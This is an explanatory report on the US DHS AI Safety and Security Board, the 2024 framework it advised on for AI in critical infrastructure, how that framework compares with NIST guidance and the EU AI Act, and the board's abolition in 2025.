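# The DHS AI Safety and Security Board and its 2024 framework for AI in critical infrastructure

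## How the board was created and who sat on it, October 2023 to autumn 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board ("the board") advised the US Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of AI in services such as electricity, water and air travel. Its members were chief executives, public officials, academics and civil rights leaders. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), after consulting the board, published the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" ("the framework"). This voluntary document set out what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government should each do to keep AI safe in those services. The new Trump administration dismissed the board's members on 20 January 2025 and abolished the board with effect from 7 March.

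### Critical infrastructure and Executive Order 14110

The US government calls sixteen sectors "critical infrastructure", among them energy, water, finance, health care and transport, and treats their disruption as a national danger. Private companies run much of this infrastructure, and they answer to different regulators. But a failure in one sector can spread to others, since water plants need power and hospitals need both power and water. When Congress created DHS in 2002, it gave the department the job of looking across the sectors, which is mostly coordination. DHS can issue binding security directives to some operators, such as pipeline companies, but it has no general power to tell a bank or a hospital how to use software. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works mainly through warnings and advice.

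On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI across the whole government. Section 4.3(a) dealt with critical infrastructure (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies that oversee a sector had to send DHS an assessment of its AI risks within 90 days, and then every year. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should handle AI-specific cybersecurity risks. DHS had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into safety guidelines for the companies and public bodies that own or run critical infrastructure. After DHS finished, the president's national security adviser and budget director had 240 days to coordinate "steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines", or parts of them. The fifth and last item, the instruction to set up the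 board, was the only one without a deadline.

Biden wanted agencies to make the guidelines compulsory, not the board's advice. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) released the guidelines on 29 April 2024, a week before the board first met. Counting from that day, the 240 days would have ended on 25 December. Nothing in section 4.3(a) provided for making the November 2024 framework compulsory. The framework was voluntary from the start and came from a body whose task under the order was to offer "advice, information, or recommendations".

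### The legal design

The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), a short notice in the Federal Register of 29 April 2024, sets out the board's terms. DHS cited as its legal bases subsection 4.3(a)(v) of the order, which contained the instruction to create the board, and section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the Secretary create any advisory committees the Secretary thinks necessary. Under section 871 alone, a Secretary could have set up the board without a presidential order and could keep it after the order was no longer in force.

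Under the notice, the board's duties were "solely advisory" and limited to submitting information, advice and recommendations to the Secretary. In its press release of 26 April, reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), DHS promised that the board would also advise infrastructure companies, other private bodies and "the broader public". The notice is the better guide to what the board could do. The board could give the Secretary a document, and DHS would then decide whether to publish it.

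The board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote and chose a vice chair. Members served two-year terms, renewable twice, "at the pleasure of the Secretary", so the Secretary could remove any of them at any time without giving a reason. They sat as "representative" members, meaning that each spoke for an organisation or an interest, so the rules expected a chief executive to argue for the company's interests. DHS ruled out appointing any of them as a "special government employee", a status for outside advisers that would have made them subject to federal conflict-of-interest law.

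DHS also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires committees to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep minutes and make their working papers available. Anyone could still request documents from DHS under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to its usual exceptions. DHS cited the "sensitive nature of the subject matter" as its reason for the exemption. That is a fair reason to close a discussion of how an attacker might use AI against a power grid, but a weaker one for closing a discussion of voluntary guidance that DHS meant to publish anyway.

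Section 871, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires a Secretary who exempts a committee from FACA to publish a notice "identifying its purpose and membership". The Federal Register notice of 29 April gives the board's purpose and the kinds of people who would serve on it, but does not name them. A description by category may be enough to satisfy the statute. DHS had listed the members in a press release three days earlier.

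Section 871 also ends a committee two years after its creation unless the Secretary extends it in writing, for up to two years at a time. Without an extension, the board would have ended in spring 2026 in any case.

### The members

DHS named 22 people on 26 April 2024.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI, software and cloud companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe) |
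| Chip and network equipment companies | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Chuck Robbins (Cisco) |
| Infrastructure and defence companies | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Government | Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle), Arati Prabhakar (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) |
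| Civil rights and civil liberties groups | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Academia and research | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |

Thirteen of the 22 members ran large companies, ten of which sold technology. Far fewer members would have to make AI work safely inside a physical system. The other three companies were an oil company, an airline and a defence contractor, and they had to represent most of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. In a statement for the launch, Prabhakar said that "our energy system, banking, health care, and communications" needed protection, but no bank, hospital, telephone carrier, water utility or electricity company had a seat.

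FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* reports that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, who set up the board, was personally involved in choosing its members and had "no hesitation" about Altman, whom some had criticised. Mayorkas told reporters that Moore and Harrell were on the board because they were "already ahead of the curve" in thinking about AI in government, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*.

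By November the board seemed to have 23 members, one more than on the April list. When DHS launched the framework, Mayorkas told reporters that all 23 members supported it, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, which did not name the 23rd. Mayorkas may have been counting himself with the 22 appointees, since the founding notice made the Secretary of Homeland Security a non-voting member. Another possibility is Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, who was not on the April list. WashingtonExec (2024) printed his endorsement of the framework directly after that of Krishna, who was a member. But this is weak evidence that Benioff had a seat, because the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, also endorsed the framework and was not on the April list either.

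It is just as unclear who held the Amazon seat. Matt Garman replaced Selipsky as head of Amazon Web Services in June 2024, but coverage of the launch does not show whether Garman also took over the board seat or Selipsky kept it.

### The dispute over the line-up

Critics responded within days, most of them objecting to the lack of open-source AI developers, who release their models for others to download and modify. Goldman (2024), in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*, pointed out that the board had no significant representative of this group. Meta, which released its Llama models partly open, was missing, as were Elon Musk's xAI, Hugging Face and Databricks. "We were snubbed," wrote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to the companies that did get seats: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement."

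Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, described a conflict of interest in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*. Companies that sell access to closed models compete with free open ones, so if the government asks them what is safe, they have a reason to advise against open models to help their own sales. Thacker did not want the board scrapped, and expected it to be a useful place for developers, infrastructure companies and DHS to share information.

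Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, also raised a doubt about scope. "AI" covers everything from chatbots to the control of a reactor's temperature, and the members were already using the term for different things in their launch statements. Bastian praised tools for scheduling crews and predicting turbulence, which have little in common with the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

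Mayorkas responded to some of these criticisms. According to ITPro, he said it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board because of their experience and their power over where the technology went. On the conflict of interest, Goldman cites his reply to the Wall Street Journal that the executives understood the board's mission and that it was "not a mission that is about business development". He told FedScoop that social media companies were absent because theirs was "a discrete line of endeavor", separate from the board's central concern.

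The last answer may explain why X had no seat, and why Meta had none as the owner of Facebook, but it does not meet the objection. LeCun was complaining on behalf of Meta as a model developer, and Hugging Face and Databricks are not social media companies. The reply on conflicts of interest amounts to a statement of trust in the people concerned. Goldman gave a better defence of the board, arguing that a body that advises on putting AI into infrastructure needs to hear from the firms that will supply it. That justifies giving seats to OpenAI and Microsoft, but not leaving out the open-model developers, since operators can build on their models too.

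### The meetings

The board met for the first time on Monday 6 May 2024. Most of what is publicly known about the discussion comes from Mayorkas, who described it the next day at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco. Members talked about AI's effect on infrastructure security and about civil rights in DHS's own use of AI, and several warned of a "potential perpetuation of implicit bias", according to The Record's *Mayorkas*. They also began work on plans to counter malicious use of AI and its unintended effects. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports Mayorkas as saying that members treated civil rights and civil liberties as part of safety, not as a separate subject. He also left the meeting hoping that the board could help align different countries' rules.

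Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* gives a more practical list of the problems members raised in May: the lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and reluctance to share information within industries. The list is the closest thing to an agenda for the framework to come out of the meeting.

DHS planned to convene the board every quarter, which would have meant at least one more meeting before the framework appeared in mid-November. Press coverage of the launch describes no such meeting. The members may well have met in August, or worked by telephone and email through their staff. Because the board was exempt from FACA, DHS did not have to announce meetings or publish minutes.

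### Who wrote the framework

DHS named no drafters when it released the framework, and its account of how the document was written is ambiguous. The release, reprinted in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), describes a document "developed by and for entities at each layer of the AI supply chain". Taken literally, that would make the companies its co-authors. Later passages describe a more limited role. The board "identified the need" for guidance, the document came out of "considerable dialogue and debate" among board members, and each of them "informed these guidelines" with experience from their own work.

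Press coverage was vague about the board's role in writing the framework. Federal News Network reported that DHS developed it "in conjunction with" the board. Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* said DHS developed it "with" Mayorkas and the board, and FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* said DHS published it "with the board's blessing". Mayorkas called industry "intensely engaged" and "very, very helpful" in making the guidelines practical, which could describe either reviewing the framework or helping to write it.

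DHS staff most likely wrote the framework, and board members, or more probably their employees, commented on drafts, though the evidence is not conclusive. This fits the board's legal design, under which its only formal output was advice to the Secretary. Federal News Network also credits CISA, a part of DHS, with identifying the three categories of risk that the framework's recommendations are meant to address. Amodei's endorsement, which Biometric Update quotes, sounds more like a reader's than an author's. It commends the framework for what it "correctly identifies" and calls its developer provisions "key areas for continued analysis and discussion".

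DHS released no drafts, comments or votes with the framework, so Thacker's worry is hard to test. A member company could have asked for lighter duties for developers or stricter treatment of open models, and the finished text would not show who had asked.

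## What the framework asks of developers, operators and others, November 2024

### The risks it addresses

The framework builds on a risk analysis that CISA had begun a year earlier. In December 2023, CISA sent the agencies that oversee each sector a preliminary list of AI risks in three categories. CISA's definitions appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

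- **Attacks using AI.** An attacker uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or a cyberattack, for example by tricking a plant's staff into revealing sensitive information.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** An attacker manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it does something harmful.
- **Failures in design and implementation.** The system malfunctions without any attacker. Reed, in *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, lists brittleness among the common failures, meaning that a system works in familiar conditions and breaks down in others.

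A water company that has never bought AI still faces the first risk. The other two arise only when an operator or one of its suppliers uses AI.

DHS and the board then sorted possible harms into four levels by scale and severity. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the levels from lowest to highest.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Disruption or damage to an operator's own facilities, systems or direct suppliers | A design flaw impairs service to a local population |
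| Sector | Harm to a sector's operations beyond a single facility | AI systems fail at energy or water utilities |
| Systemic and cross-sector | Harm that spreads because sectors depend on each other | An AI-enabled cyberattack on the information technology sector cuts off access to critical services |
| Nationally significant | Widespread harm to safety or rights, or significant help with making weapons | AI helps someone develop a biological weapon |

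DHS had already used the three risk categories in its April 2024 guidelines for owners and operators. Reed explains that the guidelines followed the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the guidelines, operators should "govern" by setting policies, "map" their AI uses and the risks of each, "measure" those risks through repeated testing, and "manage" them by spending money and effort on controls.

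An operator who followed this advice would soon have questions that only a supplier could answer, such as how a model behaves when a sensor fails. The November framework extended the advice to suppliers. It was new in dividing the work among everyone involved. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure, but that description overlooks the April guidelines.

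### Five roles and five areas

The framework assigns responsibilities to five roles: cloud providers, AI developers, owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. It groups these responsibilities into five areas: securing environments, responsible model and system design, data governance, safe deployment, and monitoring. Baker McKenzie's summary lists these responsibilities, among others, for the three commercial roles.

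| Area | Cloud providers | AI developers | Owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environments | Vet suppliers and control access | Control access to models and data | Secure existing IT systems |
| Responsible design | Report vulnerabilities | Build in security and evaluate models against human values | Set procurement rules and human oversight |
| Data governance | Keep data confidential and available | Respect privacy and promote data quality | Protect customer data |
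| Safe deployment | Test systems | Identify AI-generated content and inform customers | Train staff and tell the public about AI use |
| Monitoring | Watch for unusual activity | Watch for attacks and support independent assessments | Retest systems and share performance data |

The term "AI developer" includes companies that "enable access to AI models or applications", so a software firm that builds a product on another company's model counts as a developer, as does the company that trained the model. One company can have several roles. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, each run data centres and sell AI services.

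### AI developers

The framework's recommendations for developers are the most varied. It asks them to look for dangerous capabilities before release. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that it recommends a strategy for identifying capabilities related to autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, cybersecurity and anything else that could affect infrastructure in high-risk settings. Such tests mostly concern what a malicious user could do with a general model, so a hospital would learn little from them about whether a scheduling tool is reliable.

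The framework also recommends that developers test a system's reliability by checking for biases, failure modes and security weaknesses, and whether it behaves as planned in normal conditions and a wide range of others. Developers should also follow "Secure by Design", the principle that makers build security into a product from the start so that customers do not have to add it.

The framework also recommends that developers evaluate whether their models fit "human-centric values". Alston & Bird describes the aim as models that are helpful, accurate, unbiased and transparent. Developers can measure accuracy against known answers, but judgments of helpfulness and transparency vary, so two companies could follow this recommendation in very different ways.

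The framework asks developers to control access to their models and data, with stricter control where the risk is higher. This is easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers than for one that releases it for download, which cannot withdraw copies people already have. The framework does not tell anyone to keep a model closed, though. The board had no significant representative of open-model developers, whose views would have been useful on this question.

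The framework asks developers to respect people's legal rights, stated choices and reasonable expectations of privacy when handling data, and to promote the quality of both the data and the model's output. It also asks them to clearly identify content that AI has generated or manipulated, and to give customers enough information to carry out their own risk assessments.

After release, developers should watch for unusual or hostile use, keep a process for receiving reports of vulnerabilities and fixing them, and have a plan for incidents. For models that present "heightened risks" to infrastructure and its consumers, they should support independent assessments. The framework seems to let developers decide which models those are and who assesses them.

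### Owners and operators

Under the framework, an operator should have procurement guidelines and examine the proposed use and its risks before it buys an AI system. It should involve senior executives in the key decisions, put safety mechanisms in place, and provide "appropriate" human involvement in consequential decisions that could harm the infrastructure. A person may either make the decision or contribute to it, which allows for systems that act within limits set by people as well as those that wait for approval each time.

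Operators often adapt AI products with their own records, and the framework asks them to protect any customer data they use for this. It also asks them to maintain ordinary cybersecurity, train their workers, and be open with the public about using AI to provide goods, services or benefits.

Once the system is running, operators should include AI in their incident response plans and keep backup arrangements. They should test the system periodically and after any incident, because a system that passed its tests at purchase can perform worse as conditions change. They should also measure its effects and, according to Security Today, share the results with developers and researchers to show how a model's behaviour relates to real-world outcomes.

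Sharing results is probably the hardest of these to achieve voluntarily. The operator bears the burden of reporting a failure, while much of the benefit goes to the developer's other customers. A report may also reveal a weakness in the operator's own defences. At their first meeting, Board members had named reluctance to share information as a problem, and a recommendation does little to change the incentives behind that reluctance.

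### Cloud providers, civil society and the public sector

The framework asks cloud providers to vet their hardware and software suppliers, control access to their systems and protect their data centres physically. They should scan for threats, including those from AI, or let customers do so. Encryption should protect the data customers use to train or adapt models. For critical services, providers should work with customers on backup plans and high-availability networks, which keep working when one part fails. They should also watch for anomalous activity and set up clear ways to report it.

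The framework encourages civil society organisations, such as universities, nonprofits and labour unions, to help write standards, educate policymakers and the public, and research AI safety. It also encourages them to include infrastructure in the standards for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. Much of this work depends on companies giving them access to systems or data.

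The framework recommends that governments use AI responsibly in their own services, support research, cooperate with other countries, and advance standards through law and regulation. A passage quoted by Federal News Network says that laws should protect fundamental rights, "simplify compliance, and clarify incident reporting processes". DHS and a board made up mostly of company chiefs therefore endorsed legislation in principle, but did not say which recommendations should be compulsory.

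### An illustration: a power utility

A hypothetical example shows how the recommendations fit together. A power utility buys an AI system to help balance its grid, where electricity supply and demand must match from moment to moment. The system forecasts both and recommends which power stations should produce more or less. A software company built it, and it runs on a cloud provider's servers.

Before the purchase, the utility works out what a wrong forecast could do. A small error might only waste fuel, while a large one on a very cold evening could cause blackouts. The developer tests the system in normal weather, in extreme weather and with some sensors missing. It needs the utility's records of past demand and emergencies to make those tests realistic. The utility needs the test results, including the failures, to decide which actions a person in the control room must approve. If the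 developer shares only an average accuracy figure, the utility could require human approval for the wrong actions.

The cloud provider secures the servers and arranges a backup. It can only choose a suitable backup if the utility tells it how long the control room could manage without the system. The utility also keeps an older forecasting method ready, protects the household meter data it uses to adapt the system, and tells its customers that AI helps run the grid.

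Suppose a utility's AI forecasts start to become less accurate after a year. The utility would notice first because it can compare each forecast with what happened. The developer can more easily find out whether a software update caused the problem and whether other utilities have it too. If the cause is an attack, the evidence may be scattered. The cloud provider might see a strange login, the developer odd inputs and the control room bad recommendations, each of which could look harmless alone. Researchers could use the utility's results to design better tests, and a regulator could set rules for who reports what to whom.

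The framework identifies these exchanges but cannot require them, though the utility can write them into its contract. A large utility might get test results and advance notice of updates this way, but a small town's utility would have less bargaining power with a big supplier.

### Recommendations with qualifiers

The framework addresses whole categories of organisation, most of which had no part in preparing it, and it is not a set of signed pledges. In the White House Voluntary Commitments, which Alston & Bird lists among the earlier work the framework was meant to complement, named AI companies had promised to take particular steps. Secretary Mayorkas said at a press briefing that he expected board members to carry out the guidelines in their own organisations, but such an expectation is much weaker than a company's promise.

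Some of the wording is also loose. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework asks developers to identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible and commercially reasonable". The first condition is sensible, since a label that works on an image may not survive in plain text. The second lets a company leave out labels because they cost too much or annoy customers. Words such as "appropriate" and "meaningful" make the recommendations on human oversight and transparency similarly loose. A document that covers sixteen sectors needs some flexibility, but terms this vague would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had failed to follow it.

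Baker McKenzie and Morrison Foerster thought in late 2024 that the recommendations could still shape industry standards. Contracts are one plausible route, because a buyer can require a seller to follow a recommendation.

### NIST's framework and the EU AI Act

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is also voluntary. The DHS framework covers a narrower field and describes in more detail who should do what. An operator could take its internal process from the NIST framework and its questions for suppliers from the DHS one.

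NIST's work has since moved closer to the DHS framework. NIST is revising its 2023 framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. In a concept note of 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a version for critical infrastructure that would help operators explain their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain.

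The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties. It treats AI as "high-risk" when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping, along with procedures for checking that a system complies. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* notes that the duties fall on companies that use these systems as well as those that supply them.

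These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted in July moved the date for infrastructure systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

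The EU duties might not apply to the utility's system at all. According to McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines say the rules cover only operators that a government has designated as "critical entities", and only AI that directly protects the infrastructure. In its examples, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but not a human-supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though the Commission accepts that the forecasting system's errors could affect grid stability.

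That boundary may change. Under the July regulation, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" is not a safety component, but any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one. A forecasting system whose error led to a winter blackout could plausibly meet the second test.

Where the Act does apply, it requires the exchange of information that the DHS framework leaves voluntary. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The Act covers far fewer systems than the DHS framework but can impose much greater demands on them.

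### The evidence on sector risks

GAO's audit, published on 18 December 2024, five weeks after the framework, examined the first round of AI risk assessments that Executive Order 14110 required. Nine agencies had produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO used existing federal guidance to choose six activities that a sound risk assessment should include, then checked each assessment against them.

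| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies identified where their sectors used AI and suggested precautions, but they had not worked out which risks were greatest, and most had not linked the precautions to particular dangers. The main gap was that only one assessment identified likelihood at all, although GAO expected agencies to evaluate a risk by estimating both how much harm an event would do and how probable it was.

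The agencies had some good excuses. They had only 90 days, and the DHS template most of them followed did not cover likelihood. CISA officials also pointed out there was little historical data on AI failures in these sectors. In many cases a precise probability would have been a guess, but even a rough ranking would have helped agencies decide which risks to address first. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

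CISA officials told GAO that the framework, too, addresses the level of impact but not the likelihood of occurrence. CISA drew up the framework's three risk categories before the flawed assessments, so the categories do not depend on them, and advice such as testing a system before relying on it is sound however likely the harm is. The gap matters more for the four harm levels, which rank help with a biological weapon as worse than a local power cut. That ranking is correct but of little use to a utility with a limited budget.

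GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix its guidance and share it with all the agencies. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and the expected completion date had moved back two years to 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a review of infrastructure policy that President Trump ordered in March 2025. The review had paused work under the 2024 presidential memorandum on protecting critical infrastructure, and DHS said that agencies would need more time to plan and act even after the review ended.

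## How the board ended and what that did to the framework, November 2024 to March 2025

### The launch

DHS published the framework on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump had said he would repeal Executive Order 14110, and he had picked Kristi Noem, the Governor of South Dakota, to replace Alejandro Mayorkas as Secretary. When the framework came out, Mayorkas had about two months left in office and could not require anyone to follow it.

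Mayorkas was relying on the board's members to follow the framework and then "catalyze other organizations in their respective spheres" to do the same, Federal News Network reports. He had already spoken to individual companies about this, according to FedScoop. Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard* summarises his cover letter, in which he also said DHS intended to work with infrastructure companies on adapting the framework to particular sectors and to talk with other countries about a common approach. The sector work would have been useful because a bank and a water company need different versions of advice such as "appropriate" human oversight.

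Mayorkas appealed to companies' self-interest, telling reporters that wide adoption of the framework "could ward off precipitous regulation", according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). This was an odd argument, since the framework itself recommends advancing standards through law and regulation. It was also badly timed. Observers expected the new administration to favour deregulation, so companies had less reason to show that they could manage without strict federal rules.

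Some chief executives publicly endorsed the framework. *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure* (Kirkland, 2024) quotes Arvind Krishna of IBM, a board member, calling the framework a "powerful tool" and looking forward to more work with DHS. It also quotes Marc Benioff of Salesforce, whose board membership is uncertain, calling the framework "a vital step". In the quoted remarks, neither named anything his company would do differently.

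### Predictions about its survival

Mayorkas was more confident about the framework than about the board. He said the framework "will endure" but said only "I certainly hope it persists" about the board. When a reporter asked whether the framework might change under Trump, he replied that future policy was "the president-elect's prerogative" (Boak, 2024, *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*).

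Two law firms broadly agreed with him. Baker McKenzie thought the framework was more likely to last than the board because industry had contributed so much to it. In January, Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote that companies might adopt the framework on their own if the government lost interest. The firm also noted that Trump had cared about protecting infrastructure supply chains in his first term, which gave the new administration some reason to continue the work. The trade article *DHS Releases AI Plan But Will It Stand*, however, warned that the guidelines might be "DOA" (dead on arrival) if Trump repealed Biden's AI policy.

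Both sides could be right, depending on what it means for a voluntary document to endure. The text could stay on a government website for years without anyone using it. But Mayorkas had promised a "living document" that would change with the industry, which required someone at DHS to keep revising it, preferably with advice from the people who had helped with the first version.

### From dismissal to abolition

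The new administration ended the board in stages.

| Date in 2025 | Document | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Executive Order 14148 | Revoked Executive Order 14110, which had told DHS to create the board |
| 20 January | Memo from Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman | Dismissed every member |
| 19 February | Executive Order 14217 | Called for more advisory committees to close, without naming the board |
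| 10 March (published 13 March) | DHS notice in the Federal Register | Abolished the board with effect from 7 March |

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he cancelled together. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March, he confirmed that the AI order was no longer in force.

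The revocation cancelled the president's instruction to have a board, but DHS had already created the board, and the new order did not require DHS to dissolve it. The board's legal authority also came from section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which only Congress could repeal, so Noem could have kept the board.

Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, sent Noem a list of DHS committees on 29 January that described the board's legal basis differently, citing only Executive Order 14110. If that were correct, the board would have lost its legal basis on 20 January. But the founding notice of April 2024 also cited section 871, and DHS used the same section to abolish the board in March, which suggests the department thought the board still existed.

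The revocation did less damage to the framework than to other parts of DHS's AI work, because there had been no plan to make the framework compulsory. It removed the mandate for the yearly sector risk assessments and for the plan to make the April 2024 guidelines compulsory.

Huffman's memo came out the same day. It immediately ended all current memberships of DHS advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) confirms that the dismissals included the AI board. The board's founding notice allowed for this.

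The memo left the committees in place. Huffman described what "future committee activities" would focus on and told the outgoing members that they were "welcome to reapply", as quoted in NTD's *Homeland Security Removing All Advisory Committee Members, Acting Director Says* (2025). For the next six and a half weeks the board still legally existed, but its only member was the Secretary, who chaired it. Noem could have appointed new members.

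The Homeland Security Advisory Council, also established under section 871, lost its members in the same memo, but Noem renewed it on 5 March, with 35 seats instead of 40 and a standard three-year term, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025). Her abolition of the AI board took effect two days later. She was therefore choosing between committees, and decided that the AI board was not worth refilling.

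In Executive Order 14217, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), Trump ordered the closure of six named advisory committees, none of them at DHS, and gave three of his senior aides 30 days to propose others that were "unnecessary". Noem terminated advisory committees at DHS without waiting for that deadline, which fell on 21 March. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) attributes the decision to the Secretary, after consultation with the officials who oversee advisory committees at DHS and across the government. It mentions no recommendation from Trump's aides.

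The notice abolished eight bodies. Besides the board, they included committees on science and technology, data privacy, and cyber investigations, and councils for universities and tribal governments. The most important of these for infrastructure companies was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), an older legal forum for confidential talks between government and industry, which DHS did not replace until 2026.

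Abolishing the board was harder to reverse than dismissing its members. To bring it back, a later Secretary would have to establish a new committee under section 871, not just appoint new members.

### The administration's reasons

The administration never published a reason specific to the board. Huffman wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources" and making national security the priority. A senior DHS official told reporters that the department would no longer tolerate committees that pushed agendas against the president's, according to TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*. The March notice said only that closing the eight bodies was "in the best interest" of DHS. The department also told Inside Cybersecurity that CIPAC was one of eight committees that had "fulfilled its purpose" (Friedman, 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating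 with critical infrastructure partners*).

The charge of waste is hard to assess because the notice gives no cost for any of the eight. "Fulfilled its purpose" fits the AI board better than CIPAC, since the board had at least helped produce the framework. But DHS had set up the board to give continuing advice, and the sector versions and international talks that Mayorkas had promised were still to come.

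Opposition to Biden's AI policy probably played a part as well. Trump's order of 20 January mentions AI only in the title of the order it revokes, and its opening section attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". But Trump soon issued his own AI order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", whose title implies that the earlier policy had held American companies back. A board created on Biden's orders, with three civil rights leaders among its members, was unlikely to be renewed. Still, the March notice also closed bodies that had nothing to do with AI, so dislike of Biden's AI order cannot explain all the closures.

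### The reactions

Most of the public argument in January was about another DHS body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyberattacks. It had won respect for a harsh report on Microsoft's security failures. When Huffman dismissed its members, they were investigating how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into nine US telecommunications companies.

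Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, accused Trump of trying to "stack" the panel "with loyalists", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same article quotes Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who called such turnover fairly standard when administrations change, though she regretted any delay to the investigation. Katie Moussouris, a former member of the panel, told Axios that new members would probably have to start again, because interview notes could not replace having been in the room.

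A recent precedent supports Fixler. NTD reports that in 2021 Mayorkas removed all 32 members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council, including Tom Homan, who became Trump's border czar in 2025. Mayorkas later appointed new advisers. Huffman's memo went much further, removing the members of every DHS committee on the same day.

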